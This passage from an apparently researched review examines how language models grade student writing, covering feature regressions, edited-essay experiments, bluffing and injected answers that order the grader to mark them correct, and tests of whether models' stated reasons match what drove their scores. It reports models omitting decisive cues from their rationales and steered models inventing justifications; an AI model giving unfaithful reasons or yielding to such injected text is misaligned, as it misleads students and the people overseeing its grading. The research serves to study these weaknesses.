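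### Undergraduate psychology assignments

Among studies of current models, the most detailed measurements come from OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge that includes Corsi and colleagues' paper on university marking. The project asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark 761 psychology assignments that 125 students had volunteered. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, concludes that the models were "oversensitive to linguistic features". They gave higher marks to assignments that were longer or had more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary or more words linking ideas. These features had "broadly negligible" relationships with human marks.

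Corsi and colleagues published a fuller analysis of 608 of the assignments in October, and it changes the picture for length. They measured 33 features and reduced them to six components. They then related the components to each grader's marks by regression, comparing assignments within each university. Three components reliably predicted the human marks or the models' combined marks, and another, which contrasts conversational with formal style, reliably predicted only GPT-5.4's. For the main three, the table shows how many more marks out of 100 an assignment gets when it is one standard deviation above average on a component, which puts it ahead of about five assignments in six. These figures come from multiplying the published coefficients by each component's standard deviation, which follows from its share of the variation in the features:

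| | Human markers | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and varied vocabulary | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Complex sentences and readability | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Length and density of information | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The human markers gave at least as many marks for the length component as the models did, and the small differences could be due to chance. The report's length category is word count alone, while the paper's length component also includes density of information. Even so, the paper doesn't support the claim that human marks have almost nothing to do with how much a student writes.

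The models and humans differed most clearly on sentence complexity, which predicted all three models' marks but had no detectable relationship to the human marks. A large difference in complexity corresponded to a difference of only about one mark from the models. The human estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.32 to 0.34 per unit of the component, and the models' combined estimate of 0.34 is at its upper end. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 125 students contributed about six assignments each and the regression treats every assignment as independent.

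The models' marks were much more predictable than the human marks. The six components and the university together explained 32 to 37 percent of the variation in each model's marks and 11 percent of the variation in human marks. Human marks correlated reliably with five of the 33 features, and the models' combined mark with 20. The five included grammar errors and spelling errors, so these human markers did not simply overlook mistakes.

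Some of the gap in predictability would exist even if the models and people had the same preferences, because each assignment had only one human mark and no feature can predict the random error in it. Earlier studies of compulsory psychology courses found correlations between markers as low as 0.47. If the human marks here were that inconsistent, 53 percent of their variation would be random, and the 11 percent that the features explain would be about 24 percent of the rest. That is still below the models' figures, so random error probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The difference also varied by university. The models' combined mark correlated more strongly than the human mark with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham.

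Corsi and colleagues chose the prompts that had worked best in a trial. These gave Claude and Gemini no rubric and GPT-5.4 only brief descriptions of each grade, so the results show which features the models reward when given little guidance. Some of these features are legitimate grounds for a grade, because the marking criteria at all three universities include style, structure and presentation.

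Some of the apparent effects of language may come from the type of assignment. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models' combined marks were 6.0 below the human ones for research reports but only 1.4 below for coursework essays. Reports probably differ from essays in sentence structure and vocabulary, and the regression didn't separate the two types. If a model gave reports in general lower marks than humans did, those marks could appear to result from the kind of sentences that reports contain.

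### Do models reward length more or less than people?

OpRaise's report suggests that models reward length more than people do, while Mathew and colleagues suggest the opposite. Both claims can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Mathew and colleagues looked at the gap in points between the model's score and the human's, while OpRaise looked at how well length predicts each grader's marks.

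Suppose a model copies a teacher's scores for the newspaper letters but moves each one halfway towards 4. A short letter the teacher gave a 2 gets a 3, and a long one the teacher gave a 6 gets a 5. The model overrates the short letter and underrates the long one, yet its scores correlate with length exactly as strongly as the teacher's. Any model that uses only the middle of the scale will overrate short essays if people give most of them low scores.

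The university models used less of the scale than the human graders did. Judging by the averages and spreads that Corsi and colleagues report, the standard deviation was about 6 for the models' combined marks and 10 for the human ones. If the models had scaled down every difference among the human marks by that ratio, the length component would have been worth about 1.3 marks, but it was worth 1.9. So the models gave slightly fewer marks for length than people did, but length accounted for a larger share of the differences among the models' marks.

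Even that excess may be mostly an artifact, because random error widens the spread of human scores. If two human markers would correlate at 0.6, a proportional model would give about 1.7 marks for the length component, close to the actual 1.9. The same calculation gives 1.2 marks for vocabulary, but the models gave 2.1. So there is stronger evidence that models over-reward a rich vocabulary than that they over-reward length.

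How strongly scores are related to length also depends on the task. On Kucia and colleagues' school essays, length correlated with the human scores at 0.71 and with the model's at 0.47. For the university assignments, dividing the marks for the length component by the spread of the human or model scores gives figures comparable to those correlations, about 0.2 for people and 0.3 for the models. The two comparisons use different models and different measures of length, but the human figure changes much more than the model one. A model that gave length a similar, moderate weight on every task would seem to give it less weight than people do on school essays and more on university assignments.

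People have good reasons to treat length differently in the two settings. The rubric for the newspaper letter rewards elaborated reasons, and a student who writes three sentences can't elaborate much. Undergraduates usually write to a word limit, and most can fill it, so an extra 200 words is weaker evidence of quality.

The writers' age probably isn't the main explanation. The DREsS essays are also by undergraduates, and most of the models in Mathew and colleagues' study overrated the weak ones and underrated the strong ones as well. But those students were writing short essays in a foreign language, so age isn't the only difference. A proper test would run the same models on school and university work and measure length the same way in both. OpRaise has published its marks and feature measurements, so other researchers could already do the university half using word count alone.

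### Can agreement stand in for a feature analysis?

Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, take agreement between AI and human judges to suggest that the AI broadly values the same things in children's writing as people do, but they don't measure features of the writing. Both are executives at No More Marking, a company that sells school writing assessments with AI judges, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They use comparative judgement, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Two people agree on about 85 percent of pairs of creative writing, and the company's AI judges agree with people on 82 to 83 percent.

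The two invented graders with opposite weights would do about as well. If scores follow a bell curve and two graders' scores correlate at $r$, the share of random pairs on which they pick the same essay is

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The content grader and the language grader correlate at 0.88, which corresponds to 84 percent agreement. A judge could agree this often while weighing the qualities of the writing very differently, but not while ignoring its quality altogether.

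Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that the AI's scores rise as children get older, steeply at first and then more slowly, as in earlier research. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, the correlations between one assessment and the next were similar in both groups. These results show that the AI measures something stable that develops with age. But children also write more and spell better as they grow, so a judge that relied heavily on length or spelling could pass these tests too. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that a perfectly reliable AI could be measuring only length.

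Their best evidence comes from reading the essays on which the AI and people disagreed most. Most of these disagreements came from human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. However, slips are most likely to turn up among the largest disagreements. If the AI and people weighted an essay's features differently, this would show mainly in moderate disagreements over unusual essays, such as a lively story with poor spelling.

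Christodoulou also reports trying to think like an attacker and finding no systematic way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI. This is only partly reassuring, because Christodoulou describes imagining attacks, whereas the experts who fooled e-rater for ETS wrote essays and had them scored. A feature analysis can suggest what to try in such an attack, but showing that a feature affects the score takes experiments that change one property of an essay, such as those in *Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024).

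## What happens to the score when one property of an essay is changed?

Counterfactual essays can separate influences that an analysis of features can't. If a researcher adds grammar errors to a good letter and leaves its argument alone, a weak argument can't explain a lower score for the copy. This test would distinguish the two invented graders with opposite weights, who agree closely on ordinary essays. If the copy's language rating were 1 lower, its score would fall by 0.2 points with the content grader and 0.8 with the language grader.

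Longer answers can score higher without the judges rewarding length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges scored six sets of answers that other models had written. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers in three of the sets were about 2.3 times as long as those in the other three, and the average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 for the long sets and 0.875 for the short ones. The longer answers to a question probably scored higher because they covered more of the rubric. The long and short sets had different writers, though, and comparing an answer with an edited copy of itself would avoid that difference.

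### Editing a letter in two ways

The procedure is to choose a property, make a copy that differs only in that property, have the grader score both versions and subtract. Here are three versions of a passage from an invented letter about computers:

- Original: "Computers are good for people. My grandmother lives in Peru, and we talk on video every Sunday. Before that, she only got letters from us. So a computer can keep a family together."
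- Grammar edit: "Computers is good for people. My grandmother live in Peru, and we talks on video every Sunday. Before that, she only get letters from us. So a computer can keeps a family together."
- Order edit: "So a computer can keep a family together. Before that, she only got letters from us. Computers are good for people. My grandmother lives in Peru, and we talk on video every Sunday."

The grammar edit doesn't change the essay's ideas. The order edit puts "she" before the grandmother is mentioned and the conclusion before the evidence, but length, spelling and vocabulary stay the same because every word is kept.

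One letter proves little, because a grader may give a slightly different score each time. Researchers therefore average the change over many essays:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(s'_t-s_t\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of original essay $t$, $s'_t$ is the score of its copy and $n$ is the number of essays. Suppose the average change over 100 letters is −0.8 for the grammar edit and −0.1 for the order edit. The letter's rubric includes satisfactory organization but not grammar, so this grader's weighting is nearly the reverse of the rubric's. For the patience story, a lower score after the grammar edit would be correct, but the drop shouldn't exceed 3 of the 12 points, because the rubric allots only 3 to conventions. A rubric usually determines which way a score should move and sometimes the most it should move, but seldom the exact amount.

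### Eight edits to English learners' essays

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang and colleagues (not the team that compared comments on literature reviews) used this procedure to test graders systematically. They found that five rubrics for English learners' writing, including those for the TOEFL and IELTS exams, all cover accuracy, complexity of language, and organization. They then designed eight edits to change these qualities.

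Simple programs made five of the edits. They misspelled about 15 percent of the words, added subject-verb agreement errors, swapped words within sentences, and shuffled the sentences either within each paragraph or across the whole essay. GPT-4 Turbo made the other three. It corrected the students' errors and then rewrote the essays in more complex or simpler language.

The researchers tested two kinds of grader. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are older, smaller language models, which they trained on 9,900 scored TOEFL essays. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 received only a prompt with the question, the essay and the rubric. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 1,100 other TOEFL essays. The last row gives each grader's agreement with human scores on the unedited essays:

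| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Spelling errors added | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Agreement errors added | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Words swapped | −1.26 | −1.13 | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| More complex language | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
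| Simpler language | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| QWK with human scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The three older graders agreed with people far better than the others did, yet shuffling all the sentences in an essay hardly changed their scores. Swapping words changed their scores a lot, so they were sensitive to some changes in order. They probably didn't penalize shuffled sentences because students almost never write that way. The training essays therefore had few examples from which to learn a penalty, and ignoring sentence order would rarely lower the graders' agreement with people on ordinary test essays.

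Wang and colleagues conclude that the newer models follow the rubrics more closely, because their scores responded to all three qualities. The contrast is clear for shuffling across the whole essay but weaker for shuffling within paragraphs, where RoBERTa's scores fell slightly more than Llama's.

The test mainly checks whether scores move in the expected direction, so a grader can pass it while weighting the properties of an essay quite differently from a person. GPT-4's scores fell almost three times as far when 15 percent of the words were misspelled as when the sentences were fully shuffled. It is hard to say whether that difference is too large, because there is no common unit for measuring how much each edit harmed the essay.

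It is also debatable whether more complex language should raise the score. One student, who hoped to open a store, wrote "i wanna save up and work hard to get money". In GPT-4 Turbo's version, the student wants to "accumulate sufficient capital" and "inaugurate my own boutique". The study counts a higher score for such rewriting as correct, and Llama 3 70B raised its scores by more than a point on average. But the TOEFL rubric calls for appropriate and idiomatic wording, so a human rater might well have preferred the plain corrected version.

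### Training a newer model on human scores

The older graders had learned from thousands of human scores and the newer ones from none, so such training may improve agreement but reduce attention to the rubric. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, or training it further, on scored essays. With 100 essays, its QWK rose from 0.41 to 0.59 on the TOEFL essays and from 0.40 to 0.63 on a second collection, written by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Its QWK nearly levelled off at 400 TOEFL essays and 200 school essays, close to BERT's.

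They report that GPT-3.5 stayed sensitive to the edits throughout. They think the prompted models' main problem was scoring too strictly, and that scored examples corrected this. If so, agreement can rise a lot while a grader's priorities stay much the same. It also means that training on human scores doesn't necessarily make a model ignore organization. But these tests used at most 800 essays to train GPT-3.5, so they can't show the effect of training it on as many essays as BERT was trained on.

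Including three scored essays in the prompt had less predictable effects. On the school essays, it raised GPT-4 Turbo's QWK from 0.26 to 0.47 but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.05 for Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the newer models. All these models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how well current models grade.

The edits also affected what GPT-4 Turbo wrote about the essays. Three linguistics students read its feedback on 200 pairs of originals and edited copies, without seeing the essays, and tried to identify which feedback was for the copy. By majority vote, they picked out every copy with more complex language and 68 percent of those with added spelling errors, but only 20 percent of those with sentences shuffled throughout. The feedback often criticized the organization of the original too, so similar criticism of the copy did little to help the students distinguish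 them.

### Irrelevant changes to short answers

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a grader for a situational judgment test, in which students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and explain how to handle it. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so the grader is supposed to ignore the quality of the writing, including spelling and style. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

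GPT-5-series models first look for particular features in an answer, such as ways to resolve a conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then turns the features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 answers and scored them again. They report each effect as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the spread of the scores, so a d of −0.5 means that scores fell by half a standard deviation. These are some of the results:

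| Change to the answer | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added that names the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at a grade 3 reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
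| Rewritten at a grade 13 reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Matched with another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The grader handled these changes well. Restating the scenario made the answers 77 percent longer but did not raise their scores. Repeating an answer lowered its score. By contrast, repeated paragraphs had led e-rater to score essays too high, and in a study that Walsh and Ivan cite, repeating an answer raised another automated grader's scores by 0.93 points on a 6-point scale. Misspellings had little effect until they made the answers almost unreadable.

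The stock sentence, a promise to take a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" approach, was the only padding that raised scores. It is arguably relevant to the skills being tested, but a student could memorize it and add it to any answer. The standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained the most.

Reading level may matter a little more than the researchers suggest. They call the effect very small or negligible for differences of up to about six grades, but the average score rose by a third of a point from the simplest version to the most complex. The simplest versions were shorter, so they may have lost some content. But the versions at grade 6.5 and grade 13.2 had the same average length, and their scores still differed by 0.17 points, as much as adding the stock sentence raised the score.

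Off-topic answers lost many points but not all of them. The grader gave the lowest possible score to 35 percent of the answers matched with a question about a different skill, compared with 4 percent of the originals. Answers matched with another question about the same skill lost less, possibly because an answer about collaboration can still demonstrate collaboration under the wrong question.

The grader's design probably helped. It checks for specific behaviors and combines them with fixed weights, so the results may not apply to a model that reads an answer and gives a score directly.

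### Style that the prompt says to ignore

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essay questions. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language.

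Both models penalized the essays anyway:

| Points lost by the essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The mathematics and programming scores barely changed. The only statistically reliable effect was a 0.40-point change in Qwen's mathematics scores for non-native phrasing. So style could have little effect on these models' scores when an answer had a definite solution to check. Wording and argument are harder to separate in an essay, for the researchers as well as for the models. A casual rewrite can make a claim less precise, and then part of the penalty would be fair.

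Jadhav and colleagues report a d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays, but it isn't comparable with Walsh and Ivan's figures. Judging by the averages, Jadhav and colleagues appear to have divided the mean penalty by how much the penalty varied between essays. Their d is therefore high because nearly every informal essay lost about two points, not because the loss was very large.

### Nonsense and bluffing

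Models usually reject answers with no content. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, replaced students' science answers with fixed text, such as "I don't know", an order to mark the answer correct, or an imitation of a scoring form. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected more than 90 percent of these. In some of the failures, the answer was just the word "solution", and the model justified its grade by crediting the student with points that appeared only in the reference answer in its prompt. Qwen also often gave partial credit to real answers that humans had labeled irrelevant.

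In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026), researchers told models to bluff on difficult science questions by answering vaguely and confidently, including several possible answers, or writing at length. Judges that compared these responses with a reference answer still rated them as less correct, but gave them much higher scores on a continuous scale than when deciding between right and wrong. Essay graders nearly always use a scale with several levels, so they may be more exposed to bluffing than a right-or-wrong test would suggest. Developers can reduce the problem by training graders on examples of such tricks, which made short-answer graders significantly less vulnerable in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025).

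### Can an edit change only one thing?

An edit meant to change one property can change others, especially when a model makes it. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to simplify the TOEFL essays without changing their length, but the simplified essays were about one standard deviation shorter. The change in length may therefore explain part of BERT's 0.69-point drop. Correcting errors also involves guessing what the student meant. The student with the store planned to sell "outer collectives", which the corrected copy changed to "other collectibles", though the student may have meant coats. The more complex and simpler versions of that essay, as printed, have also lost their paragraph breaks, and paragraphing is part of organization.

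Better instructions may not remove this problem. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) compares methods for getting models to rewrite student texts so that the texts deserve a different score. On both collections of texts, the method that stayed closest to the original was not the one that best achieved the intended score.

Edits by simple programs are easier to check but can also change more than one thing. In tests by Deng and colleagues, random synonyms lowered Qwen's accuracy more than typos did, but some synonyms changed the meaning of the answer, and the model may have been right to reject those answers. Shuffling an essay's sentences keeps all the words but disrupts the organization, and may also make the argument hard to follow. Hardly any students write that way, so how a grader scores shuffled essays may not predict how it scores an ordinary, slightly disorganized one.

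Content is the hardest quality to change on its own, because changing what an essay argues also changes its wording. Wang and colleagues left content out for this reason, so their method doesn't cover a quality that counts heavily in most rubrics. One way to avoid the problem is to insert a factual error, which can take only a few words.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes such a test with seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers made seven copies of a project about earthquake data and put a different error in each. The unchanged project averaged 95 percent. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a script that generated random numbers and presented them as official measurements. A headline that misstated the main finding had no substantial effect, and neither did presenting an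 association as a causal effect. This was a single project, and one fault in a long piece of work may deserve only a small deduction. Still, a teacher would probably deduct more for a false main finding than for a broken cross-reference, which was another of the seven errors.

Most of these studies, including those by Wang and colleagues, Walsh and Ivan, and Jadhav and colleagues, also didn't ask people to score the edited copies. If GPT-4 takes off 0.8 points for misspelled words, a trained rater might take off more or less. Walsh and Ivan cite a study in which spelling errors made a large difference to human raters' scores, and teachers who see more spelling errors in an essay also tend to give it lower marks for qualities unrelated to spelling. A grader that ignored every misspelling could therefore grade less like a teacher because it followed the rubric better. To measure the difference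 between models and teachers, researchers would have to have both score the same pairs of essays, with no teacher seeing both versions of the same essay.

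## Do a model's stated reasons and the rubric's criteria drive its score?

Editing an essay can show that misspellings lower a model's score, but not how. The model may apply the rubric's spelling criterion, or the errors may lower its assessment of the whole essay. The model's rationale can help settle this only if the reasons it gives influenced the score. Researchers can test whether they did by changing the prompt or the rationale, or by recording and altering the model's internal activity while it grades.

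### Reasons written after the score

Mathew and colleagues used a prompt template that puts the score before the rationale, so the rationale can't have caused the score unless the model had worked through the essay in writing before scoring it.

A model's comment can still be faithful to the reasons for its score. Suppose the newspaper letter gets a 4 and the model comments that its examples are thin. The thin examples may have both lowered the score and led to the comment, or the model may have written the comment to suit a 4. Mathew and colleagues found that models give more praise as scores rise, which would happen in either case.

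Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained the grader in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* on reasons written to justify scores already given. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the ASAP essays with the human score for each criterion and asked it to explain each score in one sentence. One story about patience had scored 4 out of 6 for conventions. Llama credited the student with some control over grammar and cited "Being patience" and "Me and my group" as noticeable errors. It could have cited the same two errors to justify a 3. They then trained a much smaller model, T5-large, on these examples to write a score followed by a reason.

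Training on reasons as well as scores made the small model score essays more accurately. Its average QWK was 0.66 when it learned from scores alone. With the reasons added, it beat the best rival system, which reached 0.71. The model wrote each score before the reasons for it, so those reasons could not affect that score. But learning to write reasons changed the model's weights, and so changed how it scored new essays. Do and colleagues also report that both the scores and the explanations were better when the model wrote the score first.

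That is surprising if reasons help a model decide, and other comparisons of the two orders have produced conflicting results. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024) found that models scored essays better when they wrote feedback first. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model rating short passages from 0 to 2 agreed more closely with people when it gave the score first. According to *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), more reasoning effort improves models' mathematics but has not reliably improved their scoring of student answers, and reasoning models can read too much into an answer.

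Accuracy is only an indirect sign, because a rationale could determine the score and make it less accurate. Comparing the two scores for the same essay is more informative. If the model gives a 4 whether it writes its reasons before or after the score, it didn't need to write them to reach the 4.

### Reasons written before the score

A rationale written before the score can influence it, because the model computes the score from text that includes the rationale. But the model may already be likely to give a 4 once it has processed the letter, before it writes any reasons. That tendency could then produce both the reasons that suit a 4 and the score itself.

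Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its score by altering those reasons. They let the model write its rationale for a letter, stop it before it gives a score, change "gives two detailed examples" to "gives no examples", and let it continue. If the score drops, the score depended on that sentence, at least in the altered version. If the score stays the same, the sentence may not have affected it.

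Researchers have several ways to test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) credits Lanham and colleagues (2023) with asking for the answer before the reasoning is finished and with removing a step. Its own method is to insert an error and see whether the model carries it forward. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests one step at a time by adding small random amounts to the numbers in that step and checking whether the model still reaches its original answer. If the change makes little difference, the paper calls the step "decorative".

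If altering a sentence in a model's rationale changes the score to match, the rationale can influence the score, but this doesn't prove that the model's own rationale decided the original score. If the score stays the same, it may still depend on other reasons in the rationale, and erasure tests on essays have the same weakness.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

Another test adds a cue that shouldn't matter. For example, the prompt for the newspaper letter might include the line "The student's teacher expects a 5." If the model's score rises from 4 to 5 and its rationale still credits "adequate detail," the rationale has left out something that changed the score. The researcher can tell this without knowing everything else that affected the score, because they added the line and can remove it again.

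In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used such cues to show that models justify answers without mentioning the bias that influenced them. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested some of these models by planting hints to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that the models admitted relying on a hint in less than 20 percent of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) quotes 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 from the same study, so a single figure doesn't describe all the results.

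*Lie to Me* repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model mentioned the hint in 74.8 percent of the answers the hint influenced, leaving about one in four with no mention. The paper's hints were more explicit, it counted more kinds of remark as an admission, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. The rate therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and a teacher can't use a rate from one set of hints to judge how often a grader's reasons are complete. Still, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training, even after allowing for false positives.

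Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a cue test that is closer to grading. Six models chose the better of two short stories and gave a reason. The researchers added invented labels, for example that one story dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels. The table covers 100 pairs of stories. Each shift is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the first story when it had the favored label and when the second story had it. The other columns show how many of the reasons mentioned the label:

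| | Shift towards "new" | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A model has no reason to mention a label that made no difference, so these percentages should be compared with how often the label changed the model's choices. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points means it reversed its choice on at least 71 of the 100 pairs when the labels were swapped. For each of those pairs, at least one of the two choices must differ from the one it would have made without labels. The date therefore decided at least 71 of its 200 choices, or about 35 percent, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. By the same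 calculation, every model in the table mentioned each label less often than the label changed its choices, although the smaller gaps could be chance.

A model may also mention a factor that has little effect on its choices. When the models compared factual answers instead of stories, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Someone who read only the reasons would have overestimated the effect of ethnicity and missed most of the effect of education.

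The models in this test are old, and they gave each choice before the reason for it, so the reasons could not have caused the choices. The results show that reasons given afterward can omit a decisive factor, but not how often this would happen if models reasoned first.

### Supplying a score

Researchers can also give a model a score and see whether its reasons change. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, did this with 98 health research papers that specialists had reviewed and scored from 1 to 4. Three models reviewed and scored the papers, with and without a suggested score in the prompt.

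When Preiss and Yang suggested each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the model's final score matched the suggestion 32 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. A model that ignored the suggestions would have matched 25 percent of them. But when the researchers suggested the specialists' own score, the models matched it more often than they had without a suggestion, by between 6 and 20 percentage points in the seven main set-ups.

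The suggestion influenced the reasons given in the reviews as well as the scores, even though each paper under review was unchanged. When it corrected a score that had been too low, the balance of praise over criticism rose much more than when the score stayed too low.

When the suggestion lowered a score that had been too high to the specialists' level, the models' reviews still missed most of the specialists' criticisms. They covered 24 percent, compared with 20 percent when the score stayed too high, and their coverage of criticisms about method was lower, at 10 percent compared with 16. Another model extracted and matched the criticisms, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they give little sign that a model with a corrected score also finds the right reasons for it.

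For student work, a suggested score could easily be the mark on an earlier draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether earlier scores, which the researchers chose at random, influence a model's rubric-based scores from 0 to 5. In one control condition, the model learns that the work is a revision but gets no earlier score. This control matters because knowing that the work is a revision might change the model's score, whatever mark the first version received.

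### Reasons that follow a verdict

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also look inside the model for the lean towards a verdict. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. A direction is a pattern of changes to those numbers, such as raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing the effect on its output.

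Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in a language model's activations that represents approval. They had Qwen2.5 14B support or oppose 175 statements on topics such as abortion, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which its activations varied most. At the 28th of its 48 layers, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision. The direction also separated true statements from false ones in simple tasks, such as whether "a" comes before "b".

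They then steered the model along this direction while it answered factual questions, which it had to reason about first. Steering towards a wrong answer changed the reasoning too. To justify putting "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question involving toads and frogs, it dwelt on their differences when steered towards "no" and cited their biological classification when steered towards "yes".

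Steering affected the model's answers at least as strongly when it reasoned first as when it answered first. A reader couldn't always have spotted the influence. When the model wrote open-ended arguments about controversial claims, 67 percent were still sound under the strongest steering towards opposition, compared with 37 percent under the strongest steering towards support.

This shows that a verdict can shape the reasons that come before it, though it may not usually do so. The researchers imposed the lean and kept it in place while the model reasoned. Without steering, the reasoning might have corrected a mistaken lean. The tasks didn't include grading, but a model that forms an early impression of an essay and then looks for evidence would resemble the raters Lumley recorded.

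### Reading essay quality from a model's activity

Probing is a way to find out what information a model's activations contain. Researchers record the activations for essays with known human scores and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the scores:

$$\hat y=b_0+b_1h_1+b_2h_2+\dots+b_mh_m.$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_m$ are the activations for one essay at one layer, and $\hat y$ is the predicted score. The fitting procedure chooses the numbers $b$. This simple formula can only add up information already in the activations. A more flexible formula might compute the essay's quality itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model, as the forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* explains.

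In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) probed 25 base models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. Base models have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The models scored 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the grading prompt, where the model would write its score.

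With many more activations than essays, a formula could fit any set of scores perfectly, even random ones. So Huang and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large values of $b$, and tested each prediction on an essay that the probe had not seen. They measured success by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y$ is the human score and $\bar y$ is the average human score. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for worse ones. The table shows the results at each model's best layer:

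| | Short answers | Opinion emails | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Average length in words | 47 | 117 | 214 |
| Average of the models' best $R^2$ | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Models that beat chance, out of 25 | 9 | 22 | 25 |

Choosing the best of 16 to 42 layers inflates $R^2$. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues shuffled the human scores 1,000 times, refitted the probes and applied a stricter standard to models with more layers. The last row counts the models that still passed.

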